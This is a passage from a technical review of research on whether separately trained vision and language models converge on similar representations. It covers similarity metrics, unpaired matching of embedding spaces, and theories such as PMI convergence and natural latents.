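The original test also pairs each picture with exactly one caption, although a caption can fit many pictures and a picture can have many captions. Koepke and colleagues studied this with a data set that contains up to 12 generated images for each caption. The ten-neighbour score dropped from 0.119 to 0.012 as they added images, and from 0.110 to 0.008 when they instead added captions for each image.

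The neighbour score falls because the vision model's nearest neighbours are now mostly other images for the same caption, while the language model has only one vector for that caption, so its neighbours must come from other captions. CKA and RSA hardly change on the same vectors. The neighbour score therefore depends both on how well the two spaces agree and on how densely each modality fills its space. Its fall should not be counted as further evidence against convergence, and Koepke and colleagues don't count it that way.

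### How high could the score be?

The agreement between two good models given the same kind of input is a ceiling against which to judge scores across modalities. Koepke and colleagues estimated it using ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories, and captions of different lengths from Gemini. Two vision models of the same family reached an RSA score of about 0.95, and DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3 reached about 0.82. Language models also agreed closely with one another at every caption length.

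Koepke and colleagues compared 12 language models with DINOv2 and found that CKA reached 83 to 92% of the vision ceiling, while RSA reached only 51 to 58%. Longer captions raised the scores, which levelled off somewhere between 100 and 250 words. So the missing detail that Huh and colleagues had noticed explains part of the gap, but apparently not all of it.

Koepke and colleagues then looked for the source of the difference between CKA and RSA. They started with the few directions in which each network's vectors vary most and gradually added the rest. RSA between the modalities peaked at 0.75 with three directions and fell to 0.55 with all of them. The added directions are not noise, because RSA between models of the same modality barely fell when they were included. CKA stays high because the first three directions carry about 80% of its weight, so it mostly reflects the broad layout, on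 which the modalities agree.

Koepke and colleagues conclude from this that vision and language models share coarse structure but differ in finer structure, a difference they liken to the different perceptual worlds of animal species. One of their results fits this conclusion less well. Within single categories, RSA across modalities reached 77 to 85% of the vision ceiling. For the layout of the categories, it was 0.79, about 84% of the 0.94 for the weakest pair of vision models. By this measure, the modalities agree about as well on the order within a category as on the arrangement of the categories. They agree much less only when all pairs of pictures are ranked together. The contrast between coarse and fine structure is therefore clearest for nearest neighbours in large collections, and more complicated elsewhere.

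### Relations and distances

Gröger and colleagues contrasted a local score with global ones. In September 2026, You and colleagues objected that the neighbour score depends only on which items are related, whereas CKA and Procrustes distance also depend on how far apart the items are. The loss of the trend in CKA could therefore come from disagreement about distances rather than from scale.

You and colleagues separated the two factors on the same 1,024 items and a matching set of 204 model pairs. Their global score, which ignores distances, was the overlap between minimum spanning trees, the shortest networks of links that join all the items. After calibration, all 204 pairs agreed better than chance on both neighbours and trees. Both scores generally rose with model size, and they ranked the model pairs almost identically (rank correlation 0.968). You and colleagues infer that convergence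 extends beyond local neighbourhoods to global structure.

Next, they gave each shared neighbour or link a weight that shrinks as the two networks disagree about its length:

w = exp( −|log d_X − log d_Y| / τ ).

Here d_X and d_Y are the two distances, each divided by a typical large distance in its own network. A smaller τ makes the test stricter. If the distances differ by 10%, the link counts for 0.91 at τ = 1, 0.39 at τ = 0.1, and almost nothing at τ = 0.01.

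| Strictness | Neighbour score kept | Tree score kept |
|---|---|---|
| τ = 1 | 86% | 83% |
| τ = 0.1 | 39% | 35% |
| τ = 0.01 | 6% | 6% |

Some decline is automatic, because stricter weights can only lower the score. The more informative result is that the rise with model size also flattened, for both neighbours and trees. Larger models thus agreed more about which items belong together, but their agreement about the distances between items increased much less. You et al. found the same pattern in 143 pairs of video and language models.

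### A reply to all three

In October 2026, Shi and colleagues re-examined the three critical studies and ran new experiments on dozens of pretrained models. They argue that the studies reach different conclusions largely because they use criteria of different strength, at different scales and with different procedures.

Their objection to the spanning trees is the easiest to see. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link between each item and its nearest neighbour. In the five-picture example from the previous section, network A places the dog next to the cat and network B places it beyond the horse. Three of the four links in each tree join a picture to its nearest neighbour. The fourth connects the animals to the vehicles, from horse to car in A and from dog to car in B. The trees share two links, dog to horse and car to truck, and both are nearest-neighbour links, so the trees agree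 only where the nearest neighbours already do.

Real networks behave similarly. In 136 pairs of vision and language models, Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the shared tree links were nearest-neighbour links. Such links also make up about 84 to 85% of each tree, so a high share is unsurprising. Their predominance explains why You and colleagues obtained almost the same ranking from two seemingly different scores. The remaining links, called bridges, still overlapped more than chance would predict in at least 93% of the pairs, so the result doesn't rule out global agreement. But Shi and colleagues could not establish that this overlap grows with model size, as convergence requires.

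They also tested how the neighbour score changes as the collection grows, using nested sets of 256 to 16,384 captioned photographs. Between vision and language models, the median ten-neighbour score fell from 0.091 to 0.0085, losing on average about a third of its value each time the set doubled. For pairs of vision models it lost about a seventh per doubling, and for language models that differed only in their random starting weights it barely changed. Scores based on 10 and 100 neighbours were within 4% of each other when the neighbours made up the same share of the set.

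Shi and colleagues conclude that the collapse comes at least partly from a change of scale, because a fixed number of neighbours covers shorter distances as a set grows. This is largely compatible with the argument of Koepke and colleagues, who describe a larger collection as a finer test, one that vision and language models fail while models of one modality do much better. Shi and colleagues find the same difference in their own measurements. They also show that one number cannot sum up the agreement between two networks, because a neighbour score is meaningful only together with the share of the set that it covers.

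The third reply concerns the loss of the CKA trend. As Gröger and colleagues had shown, chance CKA is higher for wider representations. Shi and colleagues give the exact average for shuffled pairings:

chance CKA = √(P_A × P_B) / (n − 1),

where P_A and P_B are the effective numbers of directions in which the two networks' vectors vary. These numbers differ from layer to layer. If one calibrates the maximum over all pairs of layers, the threshold lies close to the highest chance level of any pair, even if the networks agree best at some other pair.

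Suppose the highest CKA is 0.50 for a small language model and 0.55 for a large one. If the thresholds are 0.10 and 0.30, the calibrated scores are 0.44 and 0.36, so the small model now scores higher. The large model's higher threshold may come from a single layer with an unusually high effective dimension, and that layer may not be the one that produced the 0.55.

Shi and colleagues tested the idea on four families of language models. The table gives the rank correlation between CKA and model size within each family, averaged over the vision models.

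| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend remained only in Pythia, the one family whose raw score grew faster than the threshold. When Shi and colleagues instead calibrated CKA at a fixed depth, either halfway through the networks or at the last layer, the trend kept its direction in all four families. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question, which seems right.

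But this does not vindicate global convergence either. Two of the families contain only three sizes each, too few for a statistically significant trend. In the LLaMA family, the trend also reversed when Shi and colleagues calibrated every pair of layers before taking the maximum, contrary to their prediction. The result at a fixed depth also depends on how one prepares the vectors, which makes it hard to rely on the claim that larger models agree more. Huh and colleagues had cut off extreme values before scaling each vector to unit length. When Shi and colleagues scaled the vectors of the BLOOMZ models without cutting off extreme values, the trend at mid-depth went from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA, and from 0.84 to −0.92 for the neighbour score.

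Shi and colleagues ran a further test that bears on what You and colleagues found about distances. Two networks might rank all distances in the same order and differ only in how they stretch them, so Shi and colleagues looked for a stretching that would turn one network's distances into the other's. This stretching removed at most about a thousandth of the mismatch beyond what a simple linear adjustment removed. So vision and language models also disagree about which of two pairs of items is further apart.

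### Common ground and open disputes

The five studies support several conclusions that all the groups could accept. Separately trained vision and language models agree far more than expected by chance. They agree mainly on which broad kinds of things belong together, and much less on close neighbours in a large collection or on exact distances. Models of the same modality agree much more than models of different modalities. Among the older language models, those that predicted text better also showed more coarse agreement, at least when the vectors were prepared as Huh and colleagues prepared them.

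Recent work on single modalities mostly fits this picture. *The Cross-Architecture Substrate* (2026) compares 12 vision models of different designs on more than 13,000 ImageNet photographs, and reports that they still agree after calibration, whether agreement is measured by CKA or the neighbour score. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that open-weight language models agree strongly on global structure and less on local structure. This is the opposite of what the Aristotelian hypothesis suggests, but it makes sense if coarse agreement comes first.

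Researchers disagree about whether the agreement between modalities is still growing, and whether anything beyond coarse structure grows with it. The answer may depend on which items they compare. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026) suggests that networks can place unrelated concepts anywhere relative to each other, so there is no reason to expect convergence there. It predicts that networks will agree about distant but related concepts, if researchers can separate these from the unrelated ones. This would give the remark about the orange and Bill Gates a principled basis, but the prediction has not been tested.

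It is also unclear whether researchers have been comparing the right vectors. For each word, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) takes the direction inside a network that most increases the network's tendency to produce that word. These directions mostly match across vision and language models after a single rotation. Since a rotation preserves distances, this looks like stronger agreement than You and colleagues found. However, the directions describe how a network's internal states affect its output, not how it arranges its inputs. In one test, a direction from a text-only model changed which object a second model named in an image, but the second model had learned from both images and text.

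The groups also disagree about what counts as convergence. Huh and colleagues predict a single shared representation in the long run, which a score of 0.16 or even 0.008 today doesn't refute. Koepke and colleagues would call a representation shared only if the networks agreed on fine structure. The argument from agreement depends more on how similar networks are now than on how similar they may become. Their current similarity is real but mostly limited to coarse patterns, and a coarse pattern fits more possible targets than a detailed one.

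## Can two networks be matched by their geometry alone?

Every comparison so far has relied on knowing which vectors in the two networks correspond. In unpaired matching, researchers withhold this information, and an algorithm has to match two unlabelled sets of vectors using the pattern of distances within each set.

Matching two networks by their geometry alone is a stricter test of similarity, and it also provides evidence about how symmetric their structure is. If a structure has many automorphisms, meaning relabellings that preserve every distance, then many correspondences fit equally well and geometry alone cannot identify the right one. So if an algorithm regularly finds the right one, the structure probably has few automorphisms, or only minor ones.

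### An example with four items

Suppose a network places a cat, a dog, a car and a truck on a line, at positions 0, 1, 4 and 6. All six distances are different: cat to dog is 1, car to truck 2, dog to car 3, cat to car 4, dog to truck 5 and cat to truck 6. A second network has four unlabelled vectors with the same six distances between them. The two vectors at distance 1 must be the cat and the dog, and the two at distance 3 must be the dog and the car, so the vector in both pairs is the dog. The other three can be identified the same way, so only one of the 24 possible matchings preserves all six distances.

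Now suppose the four items sit at the corners of a square. As with the ring of four acquaintances, eight of the 24 matchings preserve the pattern. An algorithm can only pick one of the eight at random. On average it will place one item in four correctly, which is no better than blind guessing, even though the items form the same square in both networks.

Exact symmetry is rare in real data, since even randomly scattered points almost never have equal distances. But two networks never agree exactly either, so near-ties matter too. A common measure of how badly a matching π fits is

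misfit(π) = Σ ( X(i, j) − Y(π(i), π(j)) )²,

where X and Y are the two tables of distances and the sum runs over all pairs of items. For the four items on the line, the correct matching has a misfit of 0. Exchanging the cat and the dog changes four distances by 1 each, for a misfit of 4. If the second network happens to put the dog at 0 and the cat at 1, the wrong matching fits perfectly and the right one has a misfit of 4. The algorithm will then confuse the two animals but still get the vehicles right.

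On the line, matching the cat with the truck and the dog with the car also nearly ties, with a misfit of only 4, because two close pairs look much the same from either end. Telling broad groups apart by geometry generally requires more than two groups, at clearly unequal distances.

Finding the matching with the least misfit is called the quadratic assignment problem. Ten items can be matched in about 3.6 million ways and thirty in more than 10³². No known method solves the problem quickly in general.

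### Words, texts and classes

Researchers first used unpaired matching to translate words. Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, recount that a linear map could carry one language's word vectors onto another's. Even a rotation was enough, and researchers could find it without any translated pairs. However, these methods often use more than geometry. Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, notes that they can draw on words the two languages share and on each word's frequency.

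In 2020 Brett Roads and Bradley Love applied the idea to how children learn words. They argued that each concept has a distinctive position among the others, and that this position is similar in images and in text, so a learner could connect the two systems without anyone naming the objects. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) describes a related simulation by Aho and colleagues. The simulated learner started with a few known links between words and images, then had to match two new words with two new images by comparing them with the concepts it already knew. It was right about 80% of the time with 21 known concepts and about 90% with 83, compared with 50% for guessing.

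*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced vec2vec, a method for whole passages of text that trains a network to translate one text encoder's vectors until a second network can't distinguish them from another encoder's. The two encoders had processed different passages, so the training data contained no matching pairs. For some encoders, every translated vector was closest to its true counterpart among more than 8,000 candidates. But the training was unstable, and Jha and colleagues reported the best of several starts. Dar's mini-vec2vec, which matches clusters of vectors and then fits a linear map, is simpler and much more reliable. Dar only conjectures that the similarities among the clusters determine the matching uniquely.

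Matching across modalities began with whole classes of objects. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, averaged a vision model's vectors for many photographs of each class and a language model's vectors for several phrases that name it. With ten classes, they could check every possible matching. For the best combinations of models, the matching with the least misfit was correct for 80% of the classes on one set of photographs and 100% on another, against 10% for random matching.

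They also tried larger sets of classes, and accuracy fell as the sets grew. Even these results somewhat overstate how well the matching works, because they had selected the classes whose distances agreed best across the two models, which requires already knowing the correct matches.

Finding the best matching is also difficult. In one ten-class test, the matching with the least misfit was correct for all ten classes, but two standard approximate methods averaged only 34% and 38% accuracy because they got stuck on worse matchings. A failed match may therefore come from a poor search rather than a tie.

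### Matching pictures with captions

Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry as a Rosetta Stone*, moved from classes to individual pictures and captions. They randomly split MS COCO, a collection of about 83,000 captioned photographs, into two halves. The algorithm received only the pictures from one half and only the captions from the other, so no picture's own caption was among the data. After centring both sets of vectors and scaling each vector to length one, the method proceeds as follows:

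1. Draw 10,000 vectors from each space and sort each sample into 30 clusters of nearby vectors.
2. Tabulate the similarities among the 30 cluster centres in each space. Search for the one-to-one matching of centres that gives the highest CKA between the two tables.
3. Repeat both steps 30 times with new samples and average the results, so that one bad clustering does little damage.
4. Use the averaged cluster matches to score how well each picture fits each caption, and pair them one to one so that the total score is as high as possible. Fit the rotation that brings the paired vectors closest together.
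5. Rotate a new sample of picture vectors into the caption space, pair each with a caption there, and refit the rotation to these pairs. Repeat this 100 times.

"Rotation" is a loose term here, since the map may also reflect the space or place it inside one with more dimensions. The pairs in the last two steps are never true pairs. At best, a picture of a kitchen is paired with the caption of a different kitchen. But a single rotation has to fit thousands of these rough pairs at once, so many of the errors can cancel out.

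The cluster matching, which Schnaus and colleagues adapted from Dar, provides a good starting point for the last step, which can only improve on the rotation it is given and tends to settle on a bad answer from a bad start. The clusters also supply information that averages and covariances may lack. Balestriero and LeCun prove this for vectors scaled to vary equally in every direction, because rotating such a cloud leaves its averages and covariances unchanged. A perfectly round cloud is the continuous counterpart of the square, with infinitely many rotations that fit. Identifying the right rotation requires further irregularities in the cloud's shape, such as an uneven arrangement of clusters.

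### How well it works

Schnaus and colleagues tested the fitted rotation on 40,504 other pictures with known captions. For each picture, they computed the share of wrong captions that lay closer to it than the right one did. This share, called the normalised rank, is 0 for a perfect match and averages 0.5 for a random one.

| Spaces matched | Average normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Two text encoders | 0.000 |
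| Gene activity and DNA accessibility in blood cells | 0.089 |
| Pictures and captions from the same dataset | 0.154 |
| Pictures and captions from different datasets | 0.236 |
| Gene activity in human and mouse cells | 0.338 |
| Tissue slides and CT scans | 0.487 |
| Galaxy images and spectra | 0.574 |

The 0.154 figure is an average over 21 combinations of vision and language models. It means about 6,200 wrong captions typically lay closer to a picture than its own caption did. CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images, scored 0.0006, or about 24 wrong captions. So unpaired matching usually finds the right region of the caption space but rarely the right caption. This is what one would expect if the modalities share mainly coarse structure.

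Some combinations did much better than average. For the vision model DINOv2 and one way of encoding captions with the language model Qwen3-8B, the rank was 0.076 after the cluster matching and 0.020 after the refinement. It was 0.43 when Schnaus and colleagues instead searched for the initial correspondence among individual items, from a random start. On this combination, existing methods that learn from known pairs needed between 100 and 500 pairs to do as well as the new method, which used none, and one of the existing methods never did as well.

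To check whether the method relies on both halves coming from a single dataset, Schnaus and colleagues matched MS COCO pictures with captions from another collection, the Stanford Paragraph Captions. The average rank rose to 0.236, mostly because of one way of encoding captions that also fails on long captions within a single dataset. They conclude that the method does not depend on recovering a hidden pairing. However, both collections describe everyday scenes, so the experiment does not test how well matching works when the mix of subjects is very different.

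Two text encoders can be matched almost perfectly. The true counterpart's rank among 8,192 candidates was 0.0000 to four decimal places for nine of ten encoder pairs and 0.0002 for the tenth, which means the counterpart was nearly always the closest candidate. In this case, the shared geometry identifies individual passages, not just broad topics.

How a text encoder is trained also affects how well it can be matched. Balestriero and LeCun reran the method with a JEPA, a network trained to give similar vectors to two views of the same thing, in this case different descriptions of one image. Its average rank was 0.018, equal to that of a language model about 70 times its size. An encoder of the JEPA's size that was trained on the same texts to predict the next word failed in half of its runs. The JEPA never processed an image, but images influenced its training indirectly, because they determined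 which descriptions belonged together and a captioning program had written most of the descriptions from images.

On a smaller collection, Flickr30k, the JEPA's match ranked the right caption first for 16% of 1,000 test pictures, though the result varied widely between runs. None of the other text encoders tested exceeded 0.3%, and chance is 0.1%.

### When matching fails

Schnaus and colleagues also applied the method to 14 pairs of data types from fields such as biology, medicine, chemistry and astronomy. CKA similarity explained 69% of the variance in success. Six pairs were matched at close to chance, and none of these had a CKA above 0.25. The two spaces in each of these pairs had little geometry in common, so symmetry probably doesn't explain the failures. Three of the six pairs also had fewer than 170 paired samples, so their CKA values are rough estimates.

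Among vision and language models, CKA explained 73% of the variance in success, while the neighbour score explained 40%. This makes sense for a method that starts by matching 30 broad clusters.

High similarity is not always enough, though. The pair with the highest CKA, 0.96, consisted of gene activity and surface proteins measured in the same cells. Its rank averaged only 0.225 and varied widely between runs. Near-ties between matchings would produce this pattern, since small differences between samples could then change which matching the algorithm chooses, but Schnaus and colleagues do not establish the cause.

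Another of their biological datasets closely resembles the four-item example. It contains cells from four cell lines, described by gene activity in one space and DNA accessibility in the other. In a typical run, the method separated all four lines and matched two of them correctly, but it swapped the other two, BJ and K562. The overall similarity was high, with a CKA of 0.86, so this looks like a real near-tie between two clusters. The 2025 paper by Schnaus and colleagues had already named symmetry as a reason a match between vision and language may be ambiguous.

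In all these cases, researchers could recognise success or failure only because they had the true pairs. Computing CKA between two spaces also requires pairs. Schnaus and colleagues acknowledge as an open problem that they cannot yet reliably tell from unpaired data whether two spaces are similar enough to match. Someone with two truly unpaired datasets could obtain a rotation from the method but would not know whether to trust it.

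In their Flickr experiments, Balestriero and LeCun ran the method five times for each of six combinations of encoders. In all six, the run that scored best on the method's own objective was also the most accurate. The score can therefore help to pick out a successful run if there is one, but it does not show whether there is one.

### From one network to another, and to the world

The coarse geometry shared by the best combinations of vision and language models must be asymmetric enough to determine which broad region of one space corresponds to which region of the other. If it had a large-scale symmetry, such as one that exchanged food with traffic and rearranged everything else accordingly, the correct matching and the exchanged one would fit equally well. An algorithm that starts from random samples should then arrive at the wrong matching in about half of its runs. This does not happen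 with the best combinations. With DINOv2 and Qwen3-8B, the average rank over five runs was 0.020, with a standard deviation of only 0.015.

This conclusion holds only at the level of detail at which the match succeeds. When pictures are matched to captions, many small swaps, such as exchanging two similar kitchens, may still fit about equally well, while matching two text encoders rules out even most of these. A failed match does not show that either structure is symmetric, because a match can also fail when the geometries differ or the search is poor.

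The lopsidedness does not have to come from learning, either. In their work on classes, Schnaus and colleagues found that untrained vision networks, and even raw pixel values, agree with language models better under the correct pairing than under shuffled ones, though less than trained networks do. They suggest this is because photographs from related categories often have similar colours, such as the green of the landscapes behind many animals.

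Matching two networks to each other also doesn't establish that either corresponds to the world. Ramidi and Scharp accept that separately trained networks share a structure, but reject the conclusion that it reveals a fundamental level of reality. Even the more modest claim that the structure is about dogs and kitchens needs further support, because someone can match two copies of a sufficiently irregular drawing dot for dot without knowing what it depicts.

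Once a cluster of picture vectors lands among captions about dogs, we can label it "dogs". As with Laakso and Cottrell's colour samples, the label comes from us and not from the distances, so captions can make the match seem to achieve more than it does.

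## Why would networks trained apart arrive at the same structure?

Vision and language models share mainly coarse structure, while networks of the same modality share much finer detail. Several theories predict some shared structure of this kind. Their predictions range from the strongest, that the distance between any two inputs is the same across networks, to the weakest, that one system's variables can be computed from another's. All of these theories depend on assumptions that real networks only partly meet.

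### Many tasks, large networks and simple solutions

Huh and colleagues begin with what training does. An architecture can compute a certain set of functions, F, and training looks for the function f in F with the lowest value of

average error of f on the training data + R(f),

where R(f) is a penalty on complicated solutions. Programmers can add such a penalty explicitly, or it can arise from the training method itself. Huh and colleagues derive one pressure towards convergence from the tasks and data, another from the size of F, and a third from R.

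Every task rules out some representations, so fewer representations work for many tasks than for one. Huh and colleagues call this the multitask scaling hypothesis. They trace the idea to the philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins, whose contravariance principle is that harder goals have fewer solutions.

Suppose a network places a cat, a dog, a car and a truck on a line, and performs each task by cutting the line at one point. To separate the animals from the vehicles, it can use eight of the 24 possible orders. If it must also separate the truck from the other three, the truck has to be at an end, and four orders remain. If it must separate the cat from the others as well, only two remain, cat-dog-car-truck and its reverse. Any two networks that perform all three tasks therefore have the same order, though one may be reversed. But the tasks do not determine the distances,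 so the dog may be close to the cat in one network and close to the car in another.

If F is fixed, adding tasks cannot add solutions. But the remaining solutions need not resemble one another, since even a small set can contain very different representations. The argument must also assume that hard tasks eliminate the differences that a similarity score would detect, and it applies only to networks that have to do many things. Huh and colleagues accept that a system for predicting protein structures and one for keeping a car in its lane may share little. They think language models do face many tasks, because predicting text draws on many abilities.

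According to the capacity hypothesis, larger networks, whatever their architecture, are more likely to converge on the same representation because they are more likely to be able to compute the best one for their training goal. Two small networks may both be unable to compute it and may end up with different approximations. The hypothesis assumes that there is a single best representation, that different training goals share it, and that training finds it. If several representations are equally good, extra capacity would not by itself lead two networks to the same one.

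Extra capacity can work against convergence, because a larger model can fit the same data in more ways. Huh and colleagues respond with the simplicity bias hypothesis, that networks tend towards simple solutions and larger networks do so more strongly. Experiments can test whether networks have this bias, but the argument also requires that the same solutions be simple for different networks. If the bias comes from a shared architecture, networks could converge on a solution that has little to do with the world. Huh and colleagues link simplicity to the world by suggesting that the laws of nature are simple.

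### One table for every modality

These pressures would make networks converge without determining what they converge to. Huh and colleagues derive one candidate for this endpoint in an idealised world made up of a sequence of discrete events. Each modality records the events one-to-one, so an event always produces the same observation and no two events share an observation.

Imagine a town where the weather in any hour is rain (a), wind (b) or sun (c). A camera records the weather as one of three pictures, and a diarist records it as one of three words. Someone trains one network on the pictures and another on the words. Both are contrastive learners, which learn to distinguish pairs of observations that occurred close together, here in successive hours, from pairs drawn at random from the whole record. The derivation has four steps:

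1. Let P(x, y) be the probability that a close pair consists of x and y, and let P(x) and P(y) be the frequencies of the two observations. A random pair consists of x and y with probability P(x)P(y). If a fraction p of the training pairs are close pairs, the odds that a given pair is one of them are p P(x, y) / ((1 − p) P(x) P(y)).
2. The best possible learner scores each pair by the logarithm of these odds, which is log( P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y)) ) plus a constant. The first term is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of x and y. It is positive if they occur together more often than chance would predict, and negative if they do so less often.
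3. The network computes its score as the inner product of two vectors, so at the optimum f(x) · f(y) = PMI(x, y) + constant.
4. Because the recordings are one-to-one, the picture of rain is exactly as frequent as the word for rain and as rain itself, and the same holds for pairs. Pictures, words and events therefore have the same PMI table, and both networks arrive at it.

The table below shows this calculation for one set of probabilities, using natural logarithms. The probabilities are symmetric, so wind followed by rain is as likely as rain followed by wind. Overall, rain occurs 40% of the time, and wind and sun occur 30% each.

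| Pair | Probability | Expected by chance | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, a | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| a, b | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| a, c | 0.05 | 0.12 | −0.88 |
| b, b | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| b, c | 0.05 | 0.09 | −0.59 |
| c, c | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.80 |

Both networks should give rain and wind similar vectors and place sun further away. Neither network needs information about the other's modality. The derivation uses only probabilities, so any other three events with the same probabilities would produce the same table. The table alone therefore can't identify which events the vectors represent.

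No vectors can reproduce this table exactly, because wind has a higher PMI with rain than with itself. The squared distance between two vectors equals the sum of their inner products with themselves minus twice their inner product with each other. For rain and wind, this gives 0.22 + 0.11 − 2 × 0.22, which is negative, and a squared distance cannot be negative. With enough dimensions, both networks would still reach the same best approximation, since they learn from the same probabilities, but its entries would not be exact PMI values.

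Huh and colleagues prove that an exact solution exists if the world is smooth enough. Their condition requires that different events never occur together more often than chance predicts, that their PMI values lie close together, and that each event occurs with itself often enough. They acknowledge that this is stricter than necessary. If we lower the probability of the pair (a, b) to 0.10 and raise those of (a, a) and (b, b) by 0.05 each, the new table fails their condition but still has an exact solution. Rain, wind and sun then form a triangle with sides of about 1.15 (rain to wind), 1.58 (wind to sun) and 1.73 (rain to sun).

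Huh and colleagues tested the idea on colours. They sampled 300,000 pairs of nearby pixels from small photographs and used PMI to calculate how strongly each pair of colours was associated. They built a three-dimensional map of the colours from these PMI values alone, and similar maps from the vectors that two language models assigned to sentences about 20 colour words. All the maps roughly resembled a standard chart of how people perceive colour differences. The comparison is informal, because they judged the resemblance by eye after rotating and scaling the maps to fit, but it shows that statistics from pixels and from text can lead to similar arrangements.

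The proof assumes that learners have unlimited data and reach the optimum, and that the modalities being compared record the same events at the same rates. A diarist who wrote only about unusual weather would violate the last assumption. Huh and colleagues present the result as only one form the shared representation could take.

### When recording loses information

Real recordings rarely correspond one-to-one with what they record. Huh and colleagues give the examples of a total solar eclipse, which words cannot fully convey, and the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is hard to put into a picture.

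Suppose the diarist writes "bad" for both rain and wind. Two consecutive entries are then both "bad" with probability 0.20 + 0.10 + 2 × 0.15 = 0.60, and the PMI of "bad" with itself is about 0.20. Its PMI with sun is −0.74, between the values of −0.88 for rain and −0.59 for wind. The language network still represents sun as different from bad weather, as the vision network does, but it cannot distinguish rain from wind because it has a single vector for both. If the diarist instead made random errors, sometimes copying an entry from a randomly chosen hour, every PMI value would move towards zero.

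Huh and colleagues propose that two networks can agree only up to a limit set by the information their inputs share and by the capacity of each network. This hypothesis is more general than what they prove, but it fits the measurements, in which vision and language models agree on coarse structure and agree more when captions are longer.

In *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) study a case where two recordings share only part of their structure. They generate sentences in artificial languages from trees of hidden symbols. A symbol at the top expands into two symbols, each expands into two more, and so on for four levels, which gives 16 words. Two languages use the same rules at the upper levels but different rules and symbols at the lower ones. The researchers produce a sentence and its translation by generating the upper part of the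 tree once and completing it separately in each language.

In these languages, the best way to predict the next word is to infer the hidden symbols from the bottom up and then work back down to the next word. If a network carries out these steps in successive layers, its early and late layers deal with symbols specific to one language, while its middle layers also contain information about the shared symbols. The theory therefore predicts that representations of different languages are most similar in the middle layers. They are not identical even there, because the network still needs the lower-level information to produce words.

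Doshi and colleagues trained separate transformers on the two languages and found this pattern. Similarity was greater when the languages shared more levels. In networks trained on both languages, it also increased with the amount of training data. According to the theory, this is because networks learn the lowest-level rules first, so a network with little data never reaches the shared levels.

In a further experiment, Doshi and colleagues trained single networks on both languages. They fitted a linear readout that identified a hidden symbol from a network's vectors for one language, then applied it to the other language. The readout worked on the second language only if the network's training data included enough sentences that mixed the two. Without mixed sentences, more data did not help, even though the vectors for the two languages were arranged similarly. A common source can therefore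 lead a network to arrange its vectors for two languages similarly without allowing the same readout to work on both.

The theory also predicts how translations should behave in real language models. Each layer carries forward language-specific information from the layer before, so removing the part of a layer's vectors that is linearly predictable from the previous layer should make the vectors for translations more similar. Doshi and colleagues confirmed this across most layers of two pretrained models, using English sentences and their Polish and Romanian translations. They suggest that pictures and captions may also be two surface forms of one hierarchy, but their experiments involve only language. They also designed the artificial languages to share their upper levels, so the results show what follows from a common hierarchy but don't establish that pictures and text have one.

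### Natural latents

Two systems can make the same predictions and still explain the data through different hidden variables. John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis argues that a wide range of minds would still use many of the same concepts, because the structure of the environment favours certain summaries of it. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a theorem about when one agent's hidden variable must be translatable into another's.

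Two agents, Alice and Bob, observe two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and agree on the probability of every combination. Each of them explains the connection between the parts with a hidden variable. The theorem involves two conditions on such a variable:

- **Mediation:** given the variable, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so it accounts for everything that connects them.
- **Redundancy:** one can work out the variable from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

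A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. For example, temperature is approximately a natural latent for two well-separated portions of a gas at equilibrium. We can estimate the temperature very precisely from either portion, and once we know it, we can learn almost nothing more about one portion from the detailed state of the other.

Suppose that Alice's and Bob's variables both mediate between X₁ and X₂. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be certain of computing her variable from Bob's, whichever mediating variable Bob uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent. In the exact case, X₁ and X₂ are independent given Bob's variable. If Alice's variable is redundant, it is a function of X₁ and also a function of X₂. Given Bob's variable, these two functions are independent but always equal, so both must be constant. Bob's variable therefore determines Alice's.

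Conversely, Bob may use either X₁ or X₂ as his hidden variable, since each trivially accounts for its own connection with the other. Alice's guarantee covers both choices only if X₁ and X₂ each determine her variable on their own, which is the redundancy condition. If Alice and Bob both use natural latents, each variable determines the other.

Natural latents do not always exist. In the weather example, let X₁ and X₂ be the weather in two successive hours. All nine combinations can occur, so knowing the weather in one hour never establishes even a vague fact about the other with certainty. The only exactly redundant variable is therefore a constant, which does not explain why sun tends to follow sun. Contrastive learners can still share the weather's PMI table, but there is no exact natural latent, so the two theories do not cover the same cases.

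Realistic examples are approximate, and the theorem allows for this. Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. Someone flips it in two batches of 1,000 and records whether heads or tails came up more often in each. Given one batch, the remaining uncertainty about the result of the other is 0.058 bits on average. The theorem guarantees that the coin's bias determines the result to within about 0.12 bits. Most of the uncertainty comes from coins that are almost fair.

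The theorem guarantees that each agent's representation can be translated into the other's, but not that the two have similar geometry. Suppose Alice records temperatures in degrees and Bob records them using a shuffled codebook. Each can work out the other's entry, but temperatures that are close together in Alice's record may be far apart in Bob's. None of the similarity scores in use would reliably detect this kind of agreement. The theorem also assumes that the agents already make the same predictions and divide the world into the same two parts.

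Wentworth and Lorell give reasons, which they describe as intuitions, to expect trained systems to use natural latents where they exist. A natural latent contains no more information than any other variable that mediates between two parts of the world, so a system with limited capacity that predicts one part from the other may tend to represent it. It also contains all the information that the two parts carry redundantly, so it would be useful to a system that must work when some inputs are missing. The theorem doesn't establish that training leads to natural latents.

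### When equal predictions force equal representations

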